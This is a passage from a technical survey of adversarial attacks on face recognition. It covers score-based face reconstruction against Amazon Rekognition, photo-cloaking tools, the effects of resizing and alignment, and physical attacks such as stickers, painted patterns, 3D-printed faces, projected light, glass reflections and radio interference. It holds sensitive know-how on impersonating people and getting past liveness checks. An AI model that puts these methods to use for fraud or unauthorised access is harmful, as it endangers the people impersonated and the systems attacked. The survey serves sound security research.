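| Hat sticker | 0.9% / 2.2% | 0% / 0.1% |

The whole-image attacks transferred far better than the wearable ones, as they mostly did in FACESEC's closed-set tests. Li and colleagues point out that the wearable patterns cover little of the face and were tuned for physical use.

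But these changes are large by the standard used so far. The bound was 40/255, five times the usual 8/255, and the typical pixel value moved by nearly 14 steps. The attacked images scored 0.63 on a common scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. A person would probably notice the noise on a clean portrait, so the 96.1% is weak evidence about attacks that have to get past a human reviewer.

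The choice of substitute model affected the success rate about as much as the choice of attack method. Plain PGD fooled Face++ in 4.9% of the LFW pairs when computed on FaceNet alone, and in 56.5% when computed on IRSE50, another public network.

Tighter bounds lower the success rates. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) used bounds of 4 and 8 out of 255. An ordinary momentum attack computed on the MobileFace network fooled that network in at least 99% of attempts. On three other networks, it succeeded in 31% to 44% of dodging attempts and 38% to 70% of impersonation attempts.

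Later methods try to close this gap by varying the substitutes. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), for example, trains them from both random and pre-trained starting points so that they differ more. However, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested PGD under several ℓ2 bounds and found a large difference between known and unknown face networks at every bound.

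### Commercial services and the end of the small bound

The strongest recent results on commercial services come from attacks that drop the size bound ε. Kim and colleagues reconstruct a face that the system accepts as the target, without having a photograph of the target. They submit 100 prepared faces and record each similarity score. A score measures how close the target's feature vector is to a known vector, which gives one linear equation, and they estimate the target's vector from the 100 equations. A generative network then turns this estimate into a picture of a face.

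On Amazon Rekognition, the pictures succeeded 92.8% of the time at a confidence threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded 13.9% of the time at the easier threshold of 90. The method needs numerical scores, so in its current form it would not work against a service that returned only yes or no.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) removes part of that protection. Some companies publicly name the commercial service behind their face login, so an attacker can buy access to the same service and prepare faces on it for at most $100. Within 5 to 30 login attempts, these faces succeed more often than chance.

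Other attacks use a generative model to redraw the attacker's own portrait. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports average confidence scores of 77.5 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun, another commercial service. *DiffAttack* (2026), which is unrelated to the purification attack of the same name, gives examples with scores of about 76 on Face++. These scores measure similarity, so they don't show how often either service would have declared a match.

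Face++ appears in most of these tests and may be an unusually easy target. *SAP-DIFF* (2025), a patch attack, succeeded 75.5% of the time on Face++ but only 19.5% on iFLYTEK and 5.5% on Aliyun. The paper suggests that Face++ may resemble the public networks used to compute the patches. If so, a high success rate on Face++ overstates the danger to other services.

When nobody checks an uploaded image, a size bound on the changes mostly restricts the attacker for no benefit. It still matters to people who want to publish a recognisable picture of themselves.

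### Cloaking one's own photographs

Companies can collect portraits from the web and build a face search engine without asking the people pictured. Two tools let people alter their pictures before posting them. Both may change the entire image, and they limit the change with a measure of visible difference instead of ε.

Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues released in 2020, targets systems that train on collected photographs. It shifts the features of the user's photographs towards those of an unrelated person, while the pictures still look like the user. A model trained on them associates the user's name with the wrong region of feature space, so it later fails to match an unaltered photograph of the user. Shan and colleagues reported complete protection in tests on commercial services at the time.

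LowKey, by Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), targets the stored gallery. It alters each posted photograph to move its features away from those of the original on several networks at once, so that a search with a new picture of the person fails to retrieve the posted ones. It also computes the gradient through face detection and alignment, a step that later methods dropped. Cherepanova and colleagues reported that LowKey reduced the accuracy of the Amazon and Microsoft services to below 1%.

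*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) objects that a user alters a photograph only once, before posting it, but the change must defeat every model that anyone builds afterwards. The company that collected the picture can keep it until a model exists that the change does not fool.

They tested this on photographs of celebrities. In each trial they cloaked one person's pictures, gave them to a recognition system together with everyone else's unaltered ones, and measured how often the system misidentified new pictures of that person. The company could either switch to a feature extractor released after the cloaking tool but not designed to resist cloaks, or run the public tool itself and train an extractor on the cloaked pictures. Either strategy could largely remove the protection.

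The second strategy is adversarial training, with the roles of attacker and defender reversed. A photograph already online can't be adapted to a new defence, so the relevant StyleAT result for cloaking is its large gain against an attacker unaware of the defence. However, the edits in that test were more visible than a typical cloak.

### Resizing and alignment

Cloaks that succeeded in tests may also fail against existing models, because deployed systems prepare images differently. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined how thirteen privacy methods had measured their success. Most shrank the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the network's input size. Deployed systems align the face first, but only TIP-IM (2021) clearly did this in its tests.

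The researchers ran the same finished images through both procedures. They computed the changes on three networks with a momentum attack and tested dodging on a fourth. The table shows the average success on 300 photographs for each size bound.

| Size bound ε | Whole photograph shrunk | Face aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 12/255 | 25.2% | 14.2% |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 37.4% |
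| 21/255 | 84.5% | 64.4% |
| 26/255 | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 91.1% |

Attacks within the standard bound of 8/255 achieved almost nothing here, whereas in FACESEC they often worked on unknown networks. The two tests differ in several ways. FACESEC attacked the aligned face directly, and Parlayıcı and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its own unaltered original. That pair starts with a similarity of 1, the maximum, so the attack has to lower the similarity much further than it would with two different pictures of the same person.

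In the main test, with 1,000 photographs and ε = 16/255, alignment cut the attack's success rate from 54.8% to 24.4%, a relative loss of 56%. Better preparation of the images for the substitute networks reduced this loss to 36%.

Most of the loss came from resampling, the step that computes the pixels of the smaller image from those of the larger one. Very little came from cropping away part of the perturbation. As a simplified example, suppose the system halves the image by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs, and the attacker has changed a row of four pixels by +16, +16, −16 and −16. The averages are +16 and −16, so the perturbation survives. If the face sits one pixel further along, the middle +16 and −16 fall in the same pair and average to zero. In the experiment, a shift of half a pixel in the shrunken image cut the attack's success on one network from 66.0% to 10.5%.

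Coarser patterns are more robust, much as they are on printed eyeglass frames. When the researchers computed the perturbation on a 64 × 64 grid and enlarged it, the half-pixel shift lowered success by 1.2 points on average instead of 30. But the coarser grid also lowered success without the shift, from 59.3% to 42.9%. It worked better to include alignment in the optimisation, as LowKey had done, with small random errors in the landmarks. In the main test, this raised success on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%.

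TIP-IM computes its changes on the aligned face, so it should do worse when the test shrinks the whole photograph. Its success rate was 17.8% in that case, compared with 42.9% after alignment.

### Newer models and commercial services

In the same study, Parlayıcı and colleagues also tried the images on three newer recognition networks that were not used to compute them. This test is relevant to the objection that later models defeat old cloaks. "Allocation" is an earlier attack by the same group that concentrates the change on the face.

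| Attack | Whole photograph shrunk | Face aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, 16/255 | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Momentum attack, with alignment in the optimisation | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Allocation | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Allocation, with alignment in the optimisation | 93.0% | 83.9% |

The plain attack had practically no effect on the newer networks once the face was aligned. The improved versions show that a cloak can work on a network the cloak's maker never used. This partly answers Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, but not their main point, because these networks already existed when the researchers designed the improved versions, and nobody can apply a new cloak to copies of photographs that a company collected years ago.

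Commercial services gave similar results. Images from the momentum attack succeeded 72% of the time in the usual laboratory test but 13.1% of the time on Face++, nearly the same as the 13.0% in the laboratory test with alignment. On Amazon Rekognition, two sets of images with success rates of 100% and 72% in the usual test succeeded 18% and 8% of the time. Adding alignment to the optimisation raised the two attacks' success rates on Face++ by 27.3 and 43.4 percentage points.

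Ten of the thirteen methods measured impersonation with the same four match thresholds, which date from 2021 and suit aligned faces. On whole photographs, these thresholds accept 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people instead of the intended 1%, which makes impersonation look easier than it is. Rerunning two published methods with corrected thresholds lowered the success rate of each from about 31% to about 14%.

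### Compression and screens

The effect of compression is harder to judge. In the 2016 printing study, JPEG compression was one of the file changes that undid most of the iterative attacks on an object recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues also varied the JPEG compression of their face images, and concluded that fragility under compression did not explain their results. A website that both shrinks and compresses an upload may still weaken an attack more than either step would alone.

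If the attacker shows the altered picture on a screen, a camera has to capture it before it reaches the network. The camera samples the picture on a grid that the attacker doesn't control, so the half-pixel problem returns, along with glare and colour errors. The closest evidence is the 2016 test with printed photographs, in which many of the attacks failed, but attacks may survive a screen better or worse than they survive paper.

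### Evidence of use outside research

Researchers carried out the attacks on Tencent, Face++, Microsoft and Amazon, largely with photographs from public collections. The results show that these services made errors under test, but none of the experiments above documents a fraud committed with a small whole-image perturbation. Test errors are much weaker evidence of a practical threat than a known case of someone opening an account or crossing a border this way.

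In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who work in the industry. Respondents considered visible but easy attacks more dangerous than imperceptible ones, and said that simple attacks had already threatened commercial products. For comparison, Cao and colleagues built an example of such an attack with a printed portrait and a coloured lamp.

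They explain this largely by what an attack requires. They estimate that a norm-bounded black-box attack usually takes 10,000 to a million queries, and the attacker also needs computing power and programming skill.

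## Masks, makeup, printed 3D faces and projected light, 2020 to 2026

The eyeglass frames of 2016 carried a fine pattern in printed colours on a flat surface, inside a fixed outline, under ordinary room light. Since 2020, some attacks have let the outline move, others have used coarser patterns or different colours, and others have replaced paper with a printed 3D face or projected light.

Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks from 2016 to 2024. They cite 26 works that tested attacks in a laboratory set-up and four that used complete systems, such as phones with face unlocking. In the laboratory tests, some groups put the attack on people and filmed them, while others photographed a picture of a face on paper or a screen, which doesn't move and has no depth.

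### Stickers that change shape and position

An attacker who uses eyeglasses fixes the mask M and then searches for colours. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) made the outline of M part of the search. Its attack, FaceAdv, puts three small stickers on the face. For each sticker, a generator produces a square pattern and a black-and-white shape to cut it with, and a discriminator checks that the shape resembles a template such as a circle or a hexagon. In the generated eyeglasses of 2018, the outline was fixed and the discriminator judged the colours instead.

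Shen and colleagues chose where to place the stickers by using the networks' gradients to map which parts of a face mattered most. These were usually close to the eyes, nose and mouth, which a sticker can't cover, so they chose five places nearby: the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose, and the two folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth. During the search, they used a 3D model of the wearer's face to bend and light the simulated stickers, and left the rest of the photograph unchanged.

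The attacker knew the target networks, which were ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet with a final layer that classifies faces as known people. In front of a camera, FaceAdv raised the success rate by about 50% over the generated eyeglasses, for both dodging and impersonation. The two attacks differ in area, position and outline, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the flexible shape.

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) makes the position of the patch a variable too. For dodging, the attacker's problem becomes

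$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \max_{\delta}\; L\big(S(x + M\delta),\, y\big)$$

where 𝓜 contains one mask for each position the patch may take. The size bound is still 255/255. The paper also tests impersonation on video, with the head turned by up to 45 degrees, at several distances and in different light. To make the pattern survive printing, the attack computes a small version and enlarges it. This worked better than the usual penalty on total variation, and it makes the pattern coarser in much the same way as FACESEC's colour-grid mask.

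### A forehead patch made of grey spots

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, from September 2025, describes a patch called GaP that needs no gradient. The attacker sends pairs of photographs to a network and receives only their cosine similarity. The search starts with a blank rectangle on the forehead and works as follows:

1. Propose about 32 soft-edged elliptical spots with random size, position and brightness.
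2. Add each spot to the patch in turn and ask the network how similar the face still is to the same person's other photographs.
3. Keep the spot that lowers the similarity most.
4. Start again from a blank patch at intervals, while remembering the best patch so far.

The search takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries, all to ArcFace. The mask is a fixed rectangle, and the pattern must be symmetrical and greyscale but can use any shade from black to white.

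These restrictions helped. Allowing colour cut the success rate on ArcFace from 80.7% to 70.1%, and dropping the symmetry cut it to 65.4%. A search that allows colour still includes every grey pattern, so colour probably hurt by giving a random search too many options for the number of queries.

The table gives dodging rates on image files from the LFW collection, with two useful controls.

| Pattern on the forehead | ArcFace (used in the search) | FaceNet (not used) |
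|---|---|---|
| Rectangle with no optimised pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

On ArcFace, almost all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. On FaceNet, using a stranger's forehead already works in about two thirds of cases, so the 86.4% success rate is weaker evidence that the pattern itself transfers.

Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper gives no comparable video figures for a plain patch or a stranger's forehead, which matters most for FaceNet. Its results include outdoor daylight, but its list of limitations describes the test as indoor.

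Most of the patch's effect came from the strip just above the eyebrows. Removing that strip nearly eliminated the effect, while trimming the top of the patch reduced it only slightly. The 2019 adversarial hat sticker also ended up as close to the eyes as the search allowed.

### Cloth masks

Covering the lower face became ordinary during the pandemic, so attackers could use a larger area without looking suspicious. In 2022, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues printed an adversarial pattern on a fabric mask, using the method described in *Face De-Identification*. Software fits a simulated mask to the contours of each training face, using only differentiable steps, and the attack searches for one pattern that works on many faces. It combines a large M, a bound of 255/255 and a universal perturbation.

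The GaP paper reports that the mask lowered ArcFace's average cosine similarity by 0.554 on CelebA and reduced re-identification to 3.34% in a test with surveillance cameras. Neither figure by itself separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding the nose and mouth. One later variant optimises realistic mask designs for impersonation, and another puts the pattern on a medical bandage and also adjusts the bandage's size and position.

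### Makeup and face paint

AdvMakeup (2021) changes only the skin around the eyes and restricts the colours and texture it can use there. A generator draws eye shadow, and penalties on style, content and image gradients keep it close to real makeup. ImU (2023) uses lipstick and needs photographs of both the attacker and the target, as well as a separate optimisation for every attacker.

The result has to be applied by hand, and nobody can paint a pattern pixel by pixel, so *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attack to stripes and chevrons. A pattern has only a width, an angle and a few colours, and no band can be narrower than a sixteenth of the image. The attack uses gradient descent on these few numbers to search for one pattern that works on everyone. FACESEC's colour grid, by comparison, has 384 numbers.

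The simulation treats paint as partly transparent:

$$x' = (1 - t)\,x + t\,P, \qquad t = 0.4$$

Inside the painted area, δ = 0.4(P − x), where P is the pattern. Even black paint on a white pixel changes its value by only 0.4 of the range, or 102 steps out of 255. The simulated attack has a large mask, a moderate size bound and a very coarse pattern. Real paint may not be as transparent as the simulation assumes.

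Borsukiewicz and colleagues also used GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Three painters then applied a random pattern and two optimised ones to 20 volunteers, who posed in five positions at two distances. This produced 1,120 photographs, including those of unpainted faces. The table shows how often, on average, ten networks correctly matched photographs of the same person.

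| Pattern | Photographs painted by GPT-5.2 | Real paint on 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overstated both their effect and the gap between chevrons and stripes. On real faces, the random pattern lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and the best optimised pattern by 19.3, so roughly a quarter of the latter's effect may come from simply having paint on the face. The volunteers wore only one random pattern, and another might have lowered accuracy more or less.

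Results also varied widely between networks. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet matched 48.7% of the pairs correctly, while the three transformer networks, which use a newer design, matched between 90.7% and 94.4%. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set the thresholds on the day, which made the attack harder. Several volunteers said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern, but the paper gives no count. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that covering the face gives simpler and stronger anonymity.

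Makeup designed by eye and glasses that block infrared light are not adversarial perturbations in this sense, because nobody has optimised them against a model.

### Printed 3D faces

A flat sticker changes the colour of a face. AT3D (2023) changes its shape as well, using a textured surface that the attacker prints in three dimensions and wears. *Face De-Identification* attributes much of its success to how it describes the surface. A 3D morphable model represents any face as an average face plus a weighted sum of typical variations:

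$$F = \bar{F} + \sum_k a_k B_k$$

Each B_k is one such variation, for instance a wider jaw, and a_k sets how much of it to add. AT3D optimises these weights instead of moving thousands of surface points separately. According to the survey, this makes optimisation faster, produces fewer poor solutions and improves transfer to unknown networks. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues found something similar when they restricted eyeglass patterns to pictures that a face generator could produce.

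In physical tests, AT3D got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems. The attack can therefore work on products, but these counts don't give its success rate. It needs a 3D printer and a close fit, and the print's resolution and reflectance affect the result.

The pixel formula describes AT3D badly. For a single photograph, one can define δ as the difference from a picture of the bare face. But a raised surface, like real glasses, can change pixels outside its own outline through shadows and misalignment, and it covers a different part of the image when the head turns. The actual constraint is on the weights a_k and the colours of the surface, which determine M and δ.

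*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) uses 3D modelling in place of laboratory tests. It simulates changes in the face and its surroundings so that different groups can repeat the same test. Its attack, Face3DAdv, optimises patches across these changes, and the paper reports that this made them considerably more effective in simulation and in front of a camera.

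### Screens and projectors

A phone held in front of the face can show colours that a printer can't, and can change them instantly. In March 2026, Leonenkova and colleagues tested patterns shown on a phone against a commercial face recognition camera whose internals they did not know. They used ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace to compute patterns for each of five volunteers, who held the phone near their mouths. Each volunteer tried five patterns per method, five times each, for a total of 125 attempts per method.

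The camera failed to identify the volunteers correctly in 56% of attempts with one version of the attack and 48% with another. Three earlier attacks shown on the same kind of screen had failure rates of 24% to 28%. The researchers state that a black, white or randomly patterned screen does not cause the failure, but they give no rates for these controls. They argue that a screen makes the penalty on total variation unnecessary, yet the version with the penalty had the higher failure rate, 56%. The two versions differ by only ten attempts among five people, which could be chance.

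The attack is called "digital-physical" because a screen displays the pattern. In terms of ε and M it is an ordinary patch, since ε allows any colour and M limits the pattern to a phone-sized rectangle.

A projector works differently because the skin remains visible under the light. Suppose a point on the face reflects a share r of the light that reaches it, the room supplies an amount a, and the projector adds l. Ignoring the camera's own processing, the camera records

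$$r(a + l), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = r\,l \ge 0$$

The projector can only brighten a point, so only pixels with a positive gradient contribute in the first-order formula. If about half of them have one, the attacker loses about half the possible gain. The size bound also varies across the face. If the projector can add 50 units of light, skin that reflects 60% brightens by up to 30 units, and dark hair that reflects 5% by up to 2.5. In a brighter room, the camera shortens its exposure and the same beam changes the picture less. Because exposure depends on the whole scene, light on the cheeks can darken the pixels outside M.

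ALPA (2020) used an ordinary projector and camera, aligned the projected pattern with facial landmarks and corrected its colours in LAB space. ProjAttacker (2025) models more of the process, according to *Face De-Identification*. It starts from a 3D model so that the pattern fits the wearer's face, calculates how projected light combines with skin and room light, and uses a neural network to imitate the camera's processing. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that ProjAttacker still relies on dedicated equipment and controlled lighting.

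Two related attacks use light without casting a visible pattern of colours. One relights the face in a natural-looking way, making smooth changes over a spatial mask that covers the whole face. The other interferes with systems that project a known pattern onto the face and calculate its shape from how the pattern bends. Those systems recognise the face from a set of points in space, so a bound on pixel values doesn't describe what the attacker changes.

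### Light that people barely see

Many cameras can record infrared light, which people can't see, so the usual assumption that large changes are visible doesn't hold for infrared attacks. Shen and colleagues describe one that shines infrared onto the face from a cap. A pixel could change by 200 steps without anyone in the room noticing. M marks where the light falls and ε can be large, but ε no longer indicates how visible the change is. A common filter in front of the sensor blocks the infrared and stops the attack.

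Another attack projects visible light onto the face, alternating between a frame that carries the perturbation and one that conceals it. Above 25 changes per second, people see only the blend. If one frame raised a pixel by 60 steps and the next lowered it by 60, the changes would average to zero for a viewer, but a camera with a short exposure could record either frame. The network may therefore receive a large perturbation even though people see almost none.

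*Face De-Identification* also describes an attack that shines an infrared laser into the camera. It can stop recognition altogether, or cause dodging or impersonation. Here M marks pixels on the sensor, which don't have to coincide with any part of the face.

### A second face reflected in glass

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, revived a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A pane of glass between the attacker and the camera reflects a picture of the target, so the camera records both faces on top of each other:

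$$x' = (1 - R)\,x + R\,G$$

G is the reflected face and R is the share of light that the glass reflects, which the paper estimates at 9%. (The paper's formula gives about 5% for one surface, and a pane has two.) The change to the image is therefore δ = R(G − x). If both faces are equally bright, no pixel changes by more than 9% of the range, or about 23 steps out of 255. The attack uses a physical object to make a fairly small change over the whole face, without access to the image file.

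The stronger attacks go well beyond that. The experiment made the reflected face up to ten times as bright as the other face, and at ten times the brightness both contribute about equally to the picture. The attacker picks a target and doesn't compute a perturbation. At full strength, the attack is closer to showing the camera a photograph of the target than to adding faint noise.

The camera filmed photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen, rather than live faces, while a tablet supplied the reflection. The table gives the share of video frames that each network accepted as someone other than the person on the laptop. The first figure in each cell uses a threshold that accepts 5% of strangers, and the second uses a threshold that accepts 1%. The averages include frames with a weak reflection or none.

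| Network | Accepted as the reflected person | Accepted as a third person |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% / 5.5% | 0% / 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% / 7.3% | 0% / 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% / 2.8% | 20.4% / 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% / 0% | 25.3% / 13.5% |

At the looser threshold, ArcFace accepted 32.75% of frames, more than any other network, but it matched most of them to someone who appeared in neither picture. Both thresholds are much looser than the 0.1% used in FACESEC.

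Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the attack evades detectors designed to spot pictures shown to a camera. With the attack at full strength, three such detectors accepted 80% to 95% of frames as a live person. But they accepted 90% to 95% of frames without any reflection, even though the frames showed a photograph on a laptop. The researchers treat the laptop picture as a stand-in for a live face, but a working detector should have flagged it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a better detector would respond to the reflection.

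They argue that a test with living people would not change their conclusions. This seems doubtful, because they strengthened the attack by dimming the laptop, and an attacker cannot dim a person's face in the same way.

### Interference with the camera's electronics

Three months earlier, in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), the same two researchers used radio-frequency interference to add moving, coloured vertical lines to the pictures from an unmodified phone's front camera. They chose the signal because it produced noticeable distortion, and they did not optimise it against any network. The camera again filmed photographs on a laptop screen, this time of 50 people.

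The table shows how often each network failed to match two frames of the same person, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers.

| Network | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l and antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka count five of the seven networks as vulnerable, but the evidence is clear only for VeriLook and DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. For the other three, the rise in errors is about two points, with a standard deviation near 20. At a looser threshold, GhostFaceNet made slightly fewer errors with interference than without it.

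Another limitation is that the researchers compared frames from the same clip, so both images contained the lines. A phone would usually compare the disturbed picture with a clean stored one, and the attack could work better or worse in that case.

In the pixel formula, the mask would be all ones, since lines can appear anywhere, but the attacker has no size bound ε to meet. The attacker controls a signal u, which the camera's electronics turn into a perturbation δ that depends on u and the sensor's timing. One can measure the size of δ afterwards, but the formula can't be used to determine which perturbations are available, because the attacker can't set pixels one by one.

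### Glasses surrounded by faint noise

*Face De-Identification* mentions an attack that combines a local patch with faint noise over the rest of the face. It comes from Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, who write it with two masks:

$$x' = x + M_s\,\delta_s + M_p\,\delta_p$$

M_p covers an eyeglass frame, where the change δ_p may be large. M_s covers the rest of the face, where δ_s is meant to stay small. The same attack fits the standard problem if ε varies by pixel, with 255/255 on the frame and a small value elsewhere.

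By the earlier rough calculation, a frame covering 6.5% of the image allows a total change of about 4,892. Noise of 8/255 over the remaining 140,744 values could add another 4,415, nearly doubling the total without changing how the frame looks.

Singh and colleagues intended this attack for printed photographs, although the survey lists it among wearable accessories. The noise cannot be worn. Instead, an attacker submits an altered, printed photograph when registering with a system, and the system later accepts another person at the gate. The researchers printed the altered photographs and took about 20 usable pictures of each one in varying light and from different angles. They tested ten photographs this way for each combination of methods.

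The table shows how well impersonations that had succeeded as image files still worked after printing. The ranges cover four ways of computing the attack. The newer smoothness penalty smooths only changes above a threshold.

| Smoothness penalty | Glasses only | Glasses and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, as in 2016 | 25% to 45% | 70% to 83% |
| Newer penalty | 32% to 43% | 71% to 89% |

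Adding the noise roughly doubled the success rate under either penalty. It is less clear how faint the noise was, because the paper sets ε = 1, the full pixel range, for every attack and gives no separate bound for δ_s. Singh and colleagues say that very small noise helps only on image files, because printing cancels it, and that larger noise helps in print but is easier to see. The gains in the table probably needed noise that a careful viewer could notice.

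They also printed faces with noise alone, which the 2016 eyeglass team had not tested when it judged whole-face attacks impractical. They tried seven values of the bound ε, from about 5 out of 255 to the full range, with three faces at each. As ε increased, the printed attacks succeeded more often and the noise became more conspicuous. Three faces per bound are too few to show how large a perturbation must be to survive printing, or whether it is still faint at that size.
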